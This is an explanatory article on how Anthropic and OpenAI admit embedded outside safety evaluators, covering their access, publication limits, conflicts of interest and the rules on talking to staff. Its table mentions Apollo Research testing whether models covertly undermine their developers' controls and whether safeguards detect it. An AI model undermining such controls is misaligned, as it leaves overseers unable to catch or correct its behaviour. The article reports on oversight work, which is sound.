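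The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators work, and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. Anthropic replied that the report didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports. The fear is reasonable, but details of how a company trains a model can be both trade secrets and the best evidence of whether the model is dangerous.

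### METR inside Anthropic

Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that by 15 October, Anthropic had given six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic guarantees its unredacted risk reports to as few as 200 employees, so the six METR employees probably see more of the evidence on risk than most Anthropic staff do.

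Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on its risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what was removed. This improves on METR's earlier review of the automated research section, which Anthropic could have blocked altogether.

Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic encourages employees to share information with the evaluators as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk. An employee who doubts a "very low" rating can take her reasons to an evaluator who has the access to check them and no career at Anthropic to protect. METR also takes no money from Anthropic or other AI companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*.

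Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker terms. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report, and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic says it may widen this arrangement later.

The first embedded evaluator that Anthropic named was the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leads the work, and Anthropic pays for it. The two companies already run a joint business group, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture may do careful work, but a damaging report could hurt its other business with Anthropic.

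### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its own programme a month later, on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table sets out the first assessments, using the terms OpenAI and the assessors have published.

| Assessor | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly undermine their developers' controls, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; OpenAI approves which staff they may speak to |
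| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run; a second assessment, of monitoring, awaits agreement on its scope |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Studying models' internals to monitor and debug training | Main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

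Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses Apollo's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. But the evaluators have far less access than employees do. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees.

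The rules about conversations matter most to staff. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. They can't publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally attests to it or they establish it independently. For example, if an engineer told Apollo that a monitor had been switched off for a week, Apollo could look for the gap in the monitoring records. If it couldn't find proof and OpenAI declined to attest to the claim, Apollo could report that OpenAI had declined but couldn't publish the claim itself.

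Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (thezvi) describes another reason for staff to be careful. OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration. Mowshowitz doesn't claim to know whether the firings were justified, but he thinks they could discourage others from talking to outsiders. One of the three, Mikita Balesni, wrote that external auditors were still negotiating for small improvements in access that week, and that no colleague could explain why they had to, given Altman's public promise.

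OpenAI answered that embedded evaluations have no agreed standards yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to more employees. This answer is fair for a pilot, but Altman had promised employee-like access without describing it as a distant goal.

Evaluators can be short of time even when they have good access. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, reported in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that researchers from METR and Redwood Research had six days on site to investigate the Hugging Face breach and had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Alex Mallen of Redwood told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*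 (2026) that it is also very difficult to learn much from tests beyond the specific settings in which evaluators run them.

On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that embedded evaluators be required by law, which would make it harder for each company to set its own terms. For now, METR can examine Anthropic's practices as well as its models, while Mowshowitz notes that none of OpenAI's four assessments covers whether the company keeps its own safety commitments. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the first assessment with another of about eight weeks in early 2027, in which Transluce would learn how test results inform decisions to release models. If OpenAI lets Transluce publish what it learns, employees could see which results their leaders accepted and which led them to delay a release.
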